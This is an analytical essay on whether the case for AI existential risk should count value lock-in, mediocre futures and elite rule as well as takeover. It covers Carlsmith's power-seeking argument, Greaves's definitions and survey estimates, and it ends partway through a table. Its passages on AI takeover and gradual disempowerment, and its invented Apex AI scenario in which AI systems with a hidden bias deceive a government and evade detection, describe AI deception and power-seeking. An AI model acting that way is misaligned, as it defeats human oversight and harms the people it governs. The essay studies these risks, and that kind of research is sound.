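# Should the Case for AI Risk Include Value Lock-in, Mediocre Futures and Elite Rule?

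## The outcomes in dispute

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Most arguments for taking it seriously concern AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not humans survive. The usual suspected cause is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. But people could keep control of their AI systems and still end up permanently with a future far worse than the one they might have had. Some writers think a case for AI risk should include those futures too.

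Three disputed outcomes recur in the literature. Value lock-in means that one set of values or institutions becomes effectively permanent. A mediocre future is one in which humanity survives, perhaps comfortably, but achieves only a small part of the value it could have. Under elite rule, also known as extreme power concentration, a small group of humans uses AI to hold power over everyone else indefinitely. All three are non-takeover outcomes because at least some humans remain in control. They can overlap, since a ruling elite would probably try to make its own values permanent. A narrow case for AI risk counts only extinction and AI takeover, while a broad case also counts non-takeover outcomes.

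Anyone who has to put the danger into words or numbers must decide which outcomes to count. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, drafted a warning for scientists and public figures to sign that named only extinction. A funder comparing causes has to decide whether work on elite rule is a rival to work on AI takeover or part of the same problem. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, separates them in *Extreme power concentration*. The organisation ranks AI takeover first among the world's most pressing problems and lists elite rule as a separate one. Someone who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10% has to say what counts as a catastrophe. An official drafting a rule needs to know whether it should govern only how AI systems behave or also who controls them.

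### What "existential" has meant

When the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term "existential risk" into this field, he meant more than extinction. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) called a risk existential if its bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted the possible disasters into four kinds. A "bang" is a sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life goes on, but humanity never develops into what Bostrom calls posthumanity, a civilisation with far greater capacities than ours. A "shriek" is a posthuman future that contains only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. A "whimper" is a gradual and irreversible loss of nearly everything people value.

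In one of Bostrom's shrieks, a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) takes over and carries out its faulty goals. In the next one on his list, a small group controls the first superintelligence, selects its goals and founds a repressive world regime. AI takeover and elite rule have therefore appeared together in this literature since 2002. Bostrom counted either as existential only if it was permanent. He thought a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be extremely horrible but not existential, because humanity could eventually recover.

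In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) redefined an existential risk as one that threatens either to end intelligent life from Earth too early or to do "permanent and drastic" damage to its chances of developing in a desirable way. He also replaced his four kinds of existential risk with plainer ones: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. Flawed realization matters most here. It occurs when humanity reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest feasibly achievable productivity and control over nature, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". This means that only a small part of the possible value ever comes about and that nobody can feasibly put it right later. Bostrom conceded that placing a future in this class requires a value judgment, whereas identifying extinction or stagnation needs only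 a description of the facts.

The philosopher Toby Ord made the definition shorter and kept its breadth. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which can take the form of extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or an inescapable dystopia. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on existential risk, compares the definitions and quotes Ord on how much potential must be lost. He leaves the threshold vague, but requires that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". A future that loses a third of humanity's potential would therefore not count. Ord thinks that freezing the world in its present state would count, provided that humanity's potential greatly exceeds what it has now. He compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child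 does not suffer at the time, but the damage to the rest of its life may be catastrophic.

Everyday usage has never quite matched the definitions. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), objects that people more often use "existential risk" to mean extinction alone. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, looked for scholars who define the term that narrowly and found only one, though they acknowledge that other researchers consider the narrow sense the most common. These findings are compatible if writers define the term broadly but mostly discuss extinction, as Bostrom thought they did in 2013. The glossary in the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* gives both human extinction and permanent global totalitarianism as examples. The wording of the definition is still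 open to debate, and Greaves compares several rival versions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

### The takeover argument, step by step

Carlsmith (2021) set out the standard form of the narrow case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, dividing it into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and assigning a probability to each.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as science, military strategy, engineering or persuasion; they make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives; and they model the effects of gaining and keeping power accurately enough to plan around them. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. (65%)
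2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. (80%)
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway. (40%)
4. Some deployed systems will in fact seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives, and will together do more than $1 trillion of damage. (65%)
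5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. (40%)
6. This disempowerment will constitute an existential catastrophe. (95%)

Each percentage assumes that all the earlier premises hold, so one can multiply them:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

Carlsmith thus arrived at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. He called the estimate highly unstable. It reflects what one careful author believed before the present generation of AI systems existed, so it is not a current forecast. The structure of his argument has lasted better than the numbers. An appendix to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for instance, matches the review's claims to Carlsmith's premises one by one.

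Carlsmith's report is arguably the first full statement of the takeover argument, though there were earlier attempts. At about the same time, Vold and Harris set out a similar argument in numbered steps, and remarked that earlier writers had rarely, if ever, laid out its structure. But they conclude only that people could build AI systems that pose an existential threat. Carlsmith also considers whether people will build such systems and whether the result would be a catastrophe.

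The middle premises rest on a hypothesis about incentives. Carlsmith expected that sufficiently capable planners would by default have reason to gain and keep power, since power helps with almost any objective. A power-seeking AI system would work against the people trying to contain it, unlike contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. Even so, he did not think that the fifth premise followed easily from the fourth. A trillion dollars in damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human control, and he thought that serious failures might provoke product recalls, new laws or even global bans in time to prevent that outcome.

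Carlsmith's sixth premise evaluates an event, whereas the first five predict events. Following Ord, he loosely defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take. He then considered why losing control to AI systems might not be one. One possible reason is that all sufficiently intelligent minds converge on the same good objectives. He doubted this, at least if they are supposed to converge because the objectives are intrinsically right, since an AI system trained to lose at chess will not come to see that it ought to win as it grows more intelligent. He left open a second possibility, that the AI systems would be conscious or happy, or would share enough human values to make something good of the future. Ord's definition also allows for this because, as Convergence Analysis points out, Ord counts any new kinds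 of moral agent that humans give rise to as part of "humanity".

Carlsmith's reply rests on the word "unintentional". Sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be the right path, he wrote, but people should choose it knowingly and not have it forced on them by systems they have lost control of. He also admitted that he had not thought about this premise very much. Setting it to 100% would raise the product of his probabilities only from 5.1% to 5.4%. But the premise matters a great deal in the dispute about the broad case, because the definition behind it doesn't mention AI systems being in charge. Anyone who relies on that definition to show that takeover would be an existential catastrophe needs another reason to exclude a human tyranny that did just as much damage to the future. Carlsmith did not try to exclude it. He described his subject as one very specific worry and said that AI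 could cause existential catastrophes in other ways.

### Three ways to lose without a takeover

Bostrom's list of crunches includes a case of value lock-in, in which a fundamentalist religious movement comes to dominate the world and advanced surveillance makes its government immune to revolt. Bostrom did not specify AI as the means of surveillance, but it is now the obvious candidate. AI systems that read every message and never tire or defect could make a regime more stable than human informers ever could. Carlsmith's third and fourth premises are false in this world, because the AI systems do not seek power in unintended ways and obey the government as it intended. But humanity loses the ability to change its mind. The population may not even object. Ord gives a world locked into a single fundamentalist religion as an example of what he calls a "desired dystopia", one that most or all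 of its inhabitants want.

A mediocre future does not require a regime. Suppose that alignment succeeds, AI systems do as people ask, poverty ends, and humanity spreads into space with something close to the best technology that physics allows. It then fills space with minds far less happy than they could have been, or with happy minds that lack some other crucial ingredient of a good life. Bostrom calls this "unconsummated realization". Unlike a takeover, this outcome involves no conflict, and things may never visibly go wrong. The loss is apparent only in comparison with a better future that never happened, so a person who thinks that comfortable lives for everyone would be about as good as things can get will see no loss.

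Bostrom's own main example of the type is stranger and harder to distinguish from takeover. Machines replace biological minds and build a rich and capable civilisation, but they have no conscious experience, so there is arguably nobody to enjoy it. The same physical end state might result from AI systems imposing this on unwilling humans, which would be AI takeover, or from humans choosing it in the mistaken belief that their successors could feel, which would be one of Ord's desired dystopias.

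The most detailed scenario for elite rule comes from 80,000 Hours, which stresses that the companies are invented and the story stylised. In 2029 a firm named Apex AI builds an AI that does AI research as well as human scientists do, and very rapid gains follow. The US government, fearing China, merges all American AI development into a classified project under an Oversight Council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

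By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing power behind US AI. The council's economic models, which run on Apex's systems and have a hidden bias towards Apex, predict collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035 so much information passes through systems controlled by Apex and its partner that hardly anyone can get an unbiased view of events. The executives could seize the council but do not need to.

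In this scenario, AI systems deceive the government, steer its decisions and escape detection, much as they would in an AI takeover. They look misaligned to the president because they pursue goals the president never intended. But they serve the people who built them, so a perfect method for making AI systems obey their developers would have made the scenario easier to bring about. 80,000 Hours argues that some of the same dynamics could let either misaligned AI systems or the humans who control AI systems seize power. In Ord's typology, as summarised on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, the result could count as an "enforced dystopia", which some of the people living under it want and the rest do not. It would count only if the rule both lasted and wasted most of what the future could have held, and 80,000 Hours lists as an objection to its own view that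 a future under concentrated power might still be all right.

### The five claims

Critics of the broad case make three complaints. One, from Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2024), is that defining existential risk by lost value ties the whole field to one group's contested values. They point out that Bostrom's definitions put a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress in the same category as an early nuclear extinction, which they expect many people to find unintuitive.

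Critics also suspect a motte and bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim, defends only a modest one when challenged, and then returns to the bold one. In *Levels of Doom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the bold claim is that AI will kill everyone and the modest one is that AI will cause "disempowerment or worse". The post concerns disempowerment by AI systems, but the suspicion easily extends to a speaker who warns of extinction and then, when questioned, falls back on the risk of a mediocre future.

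The remaining complaint is that people who warn about comfortable futures alongside extinction will lose credibility with audiences who might have accepted the danger of takeover. This is a prediction that evidence about how audiences respond could support or refute.

Defenders of the broad case make two claims. The first is that non-takeover outcomes account for most of humanity's expected loss of value, which is the loss from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. Bostrom partly supported this view in 2013, when he called failures short of extinction "of comparable seriousness" to it, and William MacAskill goes further in the Better Futures essays.

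The other objection is that the narrow case draws people and money to misalignment and away from everything else. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people who work on AI-driven concentration of power, and even fewer who do so full time. That is good evidence that the problem is neglected, but weaker evidence that the narrow case is the reason. 80,000 Hours itself advises most readers to bear the risk in mind for now and leave the direct work to those well placed to do it, because it thinks badly executed plans could backfire.

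## Deciding what the headline claim covers

A headline claim about AI risk gives the probability of a named outcome, and people argue mostly about the probability. But two people who both put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% may have different futures in mind. Greaves sorts the possible definitions of existential catastrophe into four families. Checking the same futures against each family is the quickest way to find out which of them a claim covers.

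### Four definitions

The simplest definition equates existential catastrophe with human extinction. Greaves finds two problems with it. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only an early extinction can count as the catastrophe. And the disappearance of Homo sapiens need not be a loss if humans evolve into, or build, beings with the same capacity for thought and feeling. She revises the definition to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

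The repaired definition of existential catastrophe is awkward for anyone whose headline is that AI will kill everyone. Under it, AI systems could kill every human being without causing an existential catastrophe, if they were conscious and went on to live good lives in large numbers. Greaves adds that even AI systems with no feelings could replace humanity without causing one, provided they then created great numbers of other beings who lived well. Few people who hear the word "extinction" would expect those exceptions, so a speaker who means the death of all human beings should say so.

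A definition limited to extinction also leaves out survivors living under a permanent tyranny, which worries researchers in the field at least as much. The other three definitions therefore count any event that does about as much damage as extinction.

One way to define an existential catastrophe is by its results, as an event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. That value means whatever would be lost if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. But nobody can say with confidence at the time whether an event qualifies. If an AI-backed dictatorship takes over the world and looks permanent, but falls after thirty years, it was never an existential catastrophe. The definition can also cover strange cases, such as helping a stranger across the road. This changes, by tiny steps, who will meet whom and who will be born, and a century later one of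 those people might found a permanent tyranny. Greaves thinks this may be odd but harmless, since nobody could have foreseen it and it gives no one a reason not to help strangers.

The natural alternative is to judge an event by the prospects it leaves, using expected value. Let $V$ be the value of the future and $p$ the probabilities that the present evidence supports. Let $p_C$ be the probabilities on the supposition that an event $C$ happens, and $p_X$ those on the supposition that humanity goes painlessly extinct now. Then $C$ is an existential catastrophe if

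$$E[V,p]-E[V,p_C] > \alpha\,\big(E[V,p]-E[V,p_X]\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is "a large fraction". Greaves says one might set it at 90% but that 50% would also be reasonable, and the choice matters more than it seems to. Put the expected value of the future at 100 and extinction at 0. An AI takeover that leaves humanity a future worth 5 destroys 95% of the value and qualifies under either setting. A dictatorship that leaves a future worth 30 destroys 70%, so it qualifies at 50% and fails at 90%. Two people could agree on everything that would happen under that dictatorship and still disagree about whether to include it in their headline number.

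The phrase "on the supposition that" also needs care, as Greaves shows with a case she calls Secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world with the help of powerful AI, and only its inner circle knows that nobody can ever overthrow it, so everyone else keeps hoping. If the public later discovers the truth, its expectations for the future will collapse, and a definition based on ordinary updating would count the discovery as a catastrophe. Greaves prefers a definition based on what an event would cause. The discovery does not cause the lock-in, so the takeover remains the catastrophe. On this view, a forecast of catastrophe by 2050 must include a regime that secures permanent control in 2045, even if its subjects still expect to be rid of it by 2060.

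Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential. Greaves tries reading potential as the best future that is still possible. Under a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling, the best future is still possible, so on this reading humanity has lost no potential, which can't be right. Even extinction wouldn't count as a loss if "possible" is taken strictly, because a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle bring humanity back. She also considers reading potential as what humanity could expect if it acted as well as it can, but in many of the feared futures it doesn't act that well. The remaining option is to read potential as expected value, which makes this definition equivalent to one based on the loss of expected value.

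She prefers the expected-value definition with permanence added. Requiring permanence rules out a case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of tormented people, dies, and leaves the world to carry on as before.

| Future | Premature extinction | Value lost, judged afterwards | Expected value lost | Best possible future lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Yes, unless comparable minds replace humanity | Yes, with the same exception | Yes, with the same exception | Strictly no, though most people would say yes |
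| AI takeover, humans preserved | No | Yes, if it lasts and the AI systems create little of value | Yes, if that is the likely result | Only if recovery is impossible |
| Permanent dictatorship | No | Yes, if it destroys most of the value | Yes, if the expected loss exceeds the chosen fraction | Only if escape is impossible |
| Comfortable mediocre future | No | Yes, if some event caused it and humanity would otherwise have done far better | Only if a far better future was likely beforehand and some event closed it off | Only if improvement is impossible |

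The mediocre future fits worst because Greaves's definitions concern events, and a mediocre future may not result from any particular event. She notes that someone might count the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet as an event, but not the failure ever to build one. An event that made settlement much less likely could still fit the definitions.

The other reason follows from her formula. Suppose, for illustration, that a great future is worth 100, a mediocre one 10 and extinction 0. If the great and mediocre futures are equally likely, the expected value is 55, and an event that makes the mediocre future certain destroys 45, or 82% of it. If the great future instead has a 2% chance and the mediocre one 98%, the expected value is 11.8, and the same event destroys only 1.8, or about 15%. So the more certain someone is that humanity is heading for a mediocre future, the weaker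 their grounds for calling it an existential catastrophe on this definition. The great future would then be the exceptional event, which Greaves, borrowing a term from Ord and a colleague, calls an existential eucatastrophe, a gain as large as an existential catastrophe is a loss. Someone who wants to include mediocre futures in a broad case could reply that the right comparison is with what humanity could achieve, whatever the odds, but they would then have to say what "could" means.

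### Losing control without a takeover

Some futures are hard to classify because nobody seizes power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them, for instance by voting and shopping, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour. Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. If AI systems do the work, that dependence weakens. A state that relies on taxes from AI companies would, like an oil state, have much less reason to listen to its citizens.

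Competition pushes firms and countries to take people out of their decisions, because those that keep people involved lose ground to those that don't. Remedies may only move the problem elsewhere. If a government replaces lost wages with payments to citizens, the citizens come to rely on a government that no longer needs them. All of this can happen without any AI system planning anything, even if each one does just what its operator asked.

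Gradual disempowerment covers two rather different futures. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while an ever larger share of the economy serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. Kulveit and colleagues, who use the term, count this as an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fall. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy and eventually food, and extinction is a real possibility. The relative form is close to a mediocre future, while the absolute form may have the same outcome as a violent AI takeover. Anyone who quotes a probability for gradual disempowerment should say which form it refers to.

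In gradual disempowerment, people agree to each step, but AI systems end up with control, a result hardly anybody wanted. Whether this counts as an AI takeover depends on how the narrow case is defined. The narrow case should include gradual disempowerment if it is about outcomes, but not if it follows Carlsmith's premises, which require AI systems to seek power in unintended ways. Much of the disagreement about whether gradual disempowerment is "really" AI risk seems to come from not choosing between these definitions.

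A serious objection to the idea that control would pass to AI systems is that shareholders, directors and ministers have selfish reasons to keep their power. Without coordinating with anyone, they could ask capable AI advisers which arrangements would take that power away. If AI systems faithfully serve whoever owns them, most people might lose their influence while some keep a great deal, which would be elite rule.

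One reply is to imagine two rival organisations. The first tells its AI to make the organisation as powerful as possible, and the second does the same but insists that its human leaders stay in charge. If that condition puts the second organisation at a large enough disadvantage, the first wins, and its leaders no longer run it. This shows how humans could lose control without a rebellion by machines, but it assumes that the disadvantage is large and that the loser cannot survive. An owner whose AI manages everything on the owner's behalf may give up very little by insisting on the final say. So the objection looks strong against the claim that all humans would lose power, but much weaker against the claim that most would. A narrow case that counts only a loss of power by all humans would treat the same loss of influence by ordinary citizens as a catastrophe or as a side issue, depending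 on whether a few hundred owners kept their power.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes the forecast instead. He argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment follow the momentum of technology and leave out the people who would organise against it. Their feedback loops always make matters worse, whereas in history people have also pushed back. He adds that even the expectation of advanced AI could set off major social conflict before the technology arrives. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people would not notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape politics and culture. That explains how resistance could fail, but neither they nor Jedlička measure how strong it would be. His criticism is a reason to think gradual disempowerment less likely, but it doesn't settle what to call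 the outcome if it happened.

### Paths, outcomes and who holds the power

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also describes an alternative to a sudden seizure of power, but hers concerns the route to catastrophe. Under her "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligent AI system causes an abrupt disaster. Under her "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms from many AI systems wear society down until something sets off a collapse from which it never recovers.

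Her example is set in 2040. Fake media have ruined public debate, surveillance has spread through democracies as well as autocracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, governments are too busy with their own crises to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society in better shape might have survived the same cyberattack.

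The two hypotheses differ in where the trouble starts, how it spreads and how quickly it builds, but both end in extinction or irreversible decline, which Bostrom's and Ord's definitions already cover. Accepting the accumulative hypothesis therefore changes which dangers a person watches for, and perhaps the probability they assign to these outcomes, but it doesn't widen the list of outcomes. A badly worded claim can still exclude the accumulative scenario. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as reserving "catastrophe" for a single decisive event, which would exclude a slow decline with no obvious turning point. A narrow case that counts only extinction and AI takeover would also omit a collapse in which people survive without any AI system ruling them, although few people who make the narrow case would consider a permanent collapse less serious.

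Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has recovered from past collapses of civilisations. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This reply explains how a collapse could become global, but a collapse is existential only if the survivors can never rebuild, and it doesn't explain why they couldn't.

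Rose Hadshar, in *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, offers a two-by-two grid for sorting such cases. One axis concerns whether AI systems or humans end up with concentrated power. The other concerns whether somebody sought that power or whether it built up without anyone planning it. The cases discussed so far fit roughly like this:

| | Somebody seeks the power | Nobody plans the result |
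|---|---|---|
| AI systems end up with it | Takeover by misaligned AI systems | Gradual disempowerment |
| Humans end up with it | A coup, or the deliberate dismantling of a democracy | One country's AI lead compounds until its economy dwarfs all the others |

How quickly people lose power is a separate question from whether anyone is seeking it. Hadshar would place a ten-year plot by politicians to dismantle a democracy near the power-seeking end, even though it is slow. If competing companies released extremely persuasive AI before anyone had defences against it, most people might lose the ability to act in their own interests within months, without anyone intending it.

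Hadshar treats both axes as spectrums and doubts that arguing over exact boundaries is much use. She sees no obvious reason to think that concentrating power in human hands is better than concentrating it in AI systems, and asks people who disagree to explain why. This challenges the narrow case, which draws its boundary between the two. But she finds the grid too coarse to adopt as her preferred view, and points out that a takeover by many competing AI systems might shift power away from humans without concentrating it.

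*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, gives the most usable definition of elite rule. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The paper lists ways this entrenchment could happen. For example, a ruler with loyal AI systems would no longer need generals and officials who might turn on him, and workers and soldiers whom AI had replaced could no longer strike or desert.

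Stead and Hobbs's definition of elite rule does not depend on how good or bad the future would be. Permanent rule by a generous elite satisfies it, but would count as an existential catastrophe under Greaves's definition only if it destroyed most of the expected value. An estimate of the chance of elite rule in Stead and Hobbs's sense therefore cannot be added directly to a total for existential catastrophe. It must first be multiplied by the probability that elite rule would be that bad.

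### A slide that runs both ways

This vagueness lets speakers use a motte and bailey, retreating from a bold claim to a modest one when challenged and later returning to the bold one. Vladimir Nesov's *Levels of Doom* traces confusion in AI debates to futures in which people lose power but survive. Some listeners assume that such a future leads to extinction, while others imagine a good life, since they already feel powerless and are doing fine. Because "doom" covers both disempowerment and extinction, people can argue about it without noticing that they are discussing different things.

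Nesov's first example is someone who fears extinction but frames the argument in terms of existential risk, which also covers disempowerment. This framing is easier to defend, because showing that AI systems would probably keep some humans alive would not refute it. But many listeners do not think disempowerment is so terrible, or think it unavoidable even in a good future, so the speaker has won their agreement on a point they consider a technicality. Nesov concludes that campaigners against AI killing everyone should make their claim specifically about extinction.

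His other example is the successionist, someone who welcomes superintelligent AI for its own sake and accepts that it may displace humanity. In public, the successionist talks about abundance and stability. The retreat has the same form, but the modest claim is now cheerful. Objecting that extinction would be bad achieves little, because the successionist has not mentioned extinction and can call it unlikely.

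Critics of AI risk can do something similar by arguing that AI systems would need few resources to preserve humanity, and then dismissing the whole worry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk, predicts extinction, but Nesov thinks many of his arguments would still hold if some AI systems cared about humanity just enough to keep it in existence. If so, evidence against extinction is little reason to worry less about losing control. The broad case also makes it possible for a campaigner who mainly wants to limit the power of AI companies to open with extinction because it gets attention, and then propose measures that would do nothing to prevent it.

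### What the published numbers count

The best-known probabilities differ in which outcomes they include as well as in who gave them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which gave different respondents different versions of its question about extreme outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a 2022 tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it brought together a small group who were worried about AI and another who were sceptical. Ord gave his own estimate in 2020.

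| Source | What the number counts | Estimate | Takeover with survivors? | Elite rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, general version | AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Median 5% | Yes, if severe | Unclear |
| AI Impacts, control version | The same outcome, caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | Median 10% | Yes, if severe | No |
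| Ord | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years | About 1 in 10 | Yes | No, if the AI obeys the elite |
| Forecasting Research Institute, tournament | AI reducing humanity below 5,000 people by 2100 | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% | No | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, *Roots of Disagreement* | AI causing extinction, or a million years with fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy | Worried group 20%, sceptics 0.12% | Only if the survivors are very few or very poor | No, in a populous and rich world |

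None of these numbers includes a comfortable mediocre future as such. Only the general AI Impacts question might include elite rule, depending on whether respondents thought "the human species" had lost its power when a few hundred people held all of it. In the *Roots of Disagreement* exercise, permanent AI rule over eight billion prosperous people would not count as a catastrophe, but Ord's estimate would include it if most of humanity's potential were gone. The worried group's 20% and Ord's 10% therefore don't show that the group was twice as pessimistic as Ord.

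In the AI Impacts results, the median probability of a catastrophe from failing to control AI was 10%, twice the median for a catastrophe caused by AI in general. The first cannot be more probable than the second, because every catastrophe that comes from failing to control AI is also one that AI causes. Different people answered the two versions, and low probabilities are hard to judge, so the gap need not mean that any individual was inconsistent. But if naming a cause can move the median by five percentage points, a difference of that size between two surveys is weak evidence about whose respondents are more worried.

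A single total can hide how likely each outcome is. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at 2%, of AI takeover with human survivors at 8%, and of lasting elite rule at 10%. Suppose also that each future is counted once, by its final outcome, and that all three outcomes would destroy enough value to qualify as existential. The total is then "20% existential risk". A listener who takes "existential" to mean extinction will think the forecast chance of extinction is ten times higher than it is. Someone who makes the narrow case, counting only extinction and takeover, would report 10% from the same beliefs.

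The total can also hide changes in the risks it combines. For example, a technical advance that made AI systems much better at obeying their owners might cut the chance of takeover with survivors from 8% to 4%, but raise the chance of elite rule from 10% to 14% by making loyal AI systems easier to get. The total would stay at 20%, even though the advance would be excellent news for someone who cares only about AI takeover and bad news for an opponent of dictatorship.

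Both suppositions could easily be wrong. If a fifth of the elite-rule futures later end with the rulers losing control of their own AI systems, those two percentage points belong under takeover or extinction, and counting them in both places would inflate the total to 22%. If only half of the futures under lasting elite rule would destroy enough value to meet Greaves's definition, the total falls to 15%. Adding comfortable but mediocre futures would have a larger effect, because someone who thinks they are quite likely could arrive at "60% existential risk" while expecting most people in most of those futures to live well.

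### Whether separate figures are enough

Defenders of the broad case can include elite rule without misleading people about extinction if they publish the numbers for each outcome separately, under plain names and without a total.

Giving each outcome its own probability works quite well for the person making the claim. If a speaker puts 10% on elite rule and 2% on extinction, a critic can dispute the first figure without disputing the second, and the speaker can't defend one with evidence for the other. Separate figures also reveal disagreements that a total hides. Two people who both say 20% may discover that one puts 18% on extinction and the other 2%.

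It works less well once other people repeat the claim. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*, a LessWrong post, discusses an earlier essay's account of "hedge drift", in which a careful author's caveats fall away as others pass the claim on. The author can remain in the defensible position while everybody else spreads the bold one, and some authors may even want that. A list of three percentages is prone to this, because adding them up or quoting only the largest makes a better headline. The post has no real cure. It suggests that people who seek agreement on a simple statement should acknowledge the danger, make some effort to counter it, and be open about the bolder position they also hold.

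The post also describes how people may agree with a statement about risk and then find that others treat their agreement as support for a policy. Separate probabilities cannot prevent this. The post cites the writer Dean Ball's complaint about a public statement on superintelligence. He feared that its backers would go on to demand that global institutions hold a monopoly over the technology, though no consensus existed for that. Three well-defined probabilities would not have met his complaint, because he objected to the policy he expected to follow.

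The boundaries between categories are also unclear. The invented forecast has no separate line for gradual disempowerment, so a forecaster could count it as takeover, because AI systems end up running things, or as elite rule, because some owners keep their power. Moving three percentage points of it from one line to the other would turn 8% and 10% into 5% and 13% without changing the total or the forecaster's beliefs. A forecaster can fix this by stating a rule, such as sorting futures by who can make the final decisions once the arrangement has settled, or by giving gradual disempowerment its own figure. Even then, some futures on Hadshar's spectrums will fall between categories.

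Excluding the non-takeover outcomes would not solve the original problem either. Nesov's extinction worrier switches between extinction and the survival of a powerless humanity, and the narrow case includes both. Someone who dropped elite rule from the forecast above would still report 10%, and four-fifths of that would come from futures in which people are alive. To prevent the switching by excluding outcomes, the speaker would have to claim only extinction, report 2%, and leave out nine-tenths of the probability that prompted the warning.

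## Separating factual claims from moral judgments

Giving each outcome a probability doesn't explain why the outcome is bad. The invented forecast above gives figures for extinction, takeover with survivors and elite rule, but each belongs in a case for AI risk only because somebody thinks the outcome would be terrible. A listener can accept the figures without sharing that opinion. Better forecasts won't persuade this listener, and moral argument won't persuade someone who thinks the figures are wrong.

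### Three claims in one warning

A warning about a terrible future combines three claims: that the outcome will happen (or may), that it will last, and that it is worse than the alternative by some amount. Anyone who makes or assesses a case can write these out as separate sentences and mark each as factual or moral. "AI could trap humanity in a permanent dystopia", for example, might become:

1. By 2060, one government may control every AI system that can do the work of soldiers and police. (factual)
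2. Nobody will ever be able to remove that government or its successors. (factual)
3. Life under it would be so much worse than life without it that preventing it deserves as much effort as preventing extinction. (moral)

The claims that the government will arise and endure are factual, even though nobody can check them today, because they will turn out to be true or false. A rough test of whether a claim is factual is whether an admirer of the regime could agree with it. An admirer might accept that the government will control the machines and never fall, but not that the result is a dystopia. Forecasts of "tyranny" or "lost potential" therefore combine a prediction with a moral judgment.

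Even a plain description of power can include a moral judgment. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "domination" to mean illegitimate power over someone. He borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, but does so with the players' consent and for their benefit. The coach has power over the players without disempowering them. Whether AI systems that ran a society would be dominating its people therefore depends partly on whether their power was legitimate, and no measurement can settle that question.

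The moral claim that an outcome would be worse also depends on a forecast of the alternative. Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control of society differs from the loss of democratic human control. The same AI takeover could be worse than the democracy it ended in one country but better than the dictatorship it ended in another.

| Outcome | Will it happen? (factual) | Will it last? (factual) | How much worse is it? (moral) |
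|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | AI causes the death of every human being | Yes, unless something could bring humans back | Does the loss go beyond the deaths of those alive at the time? |
| AI takeover with survivors | AI systems make the decisions that shape civilisation | People never regain control | Does human control matter in itself, and does whatever the AI systems build have value? |
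| Value lock-in | One set of values governs institutions everywhere | No later generation can revise it | Are the values bad, or is it bad to be unable to revise even good ones? |
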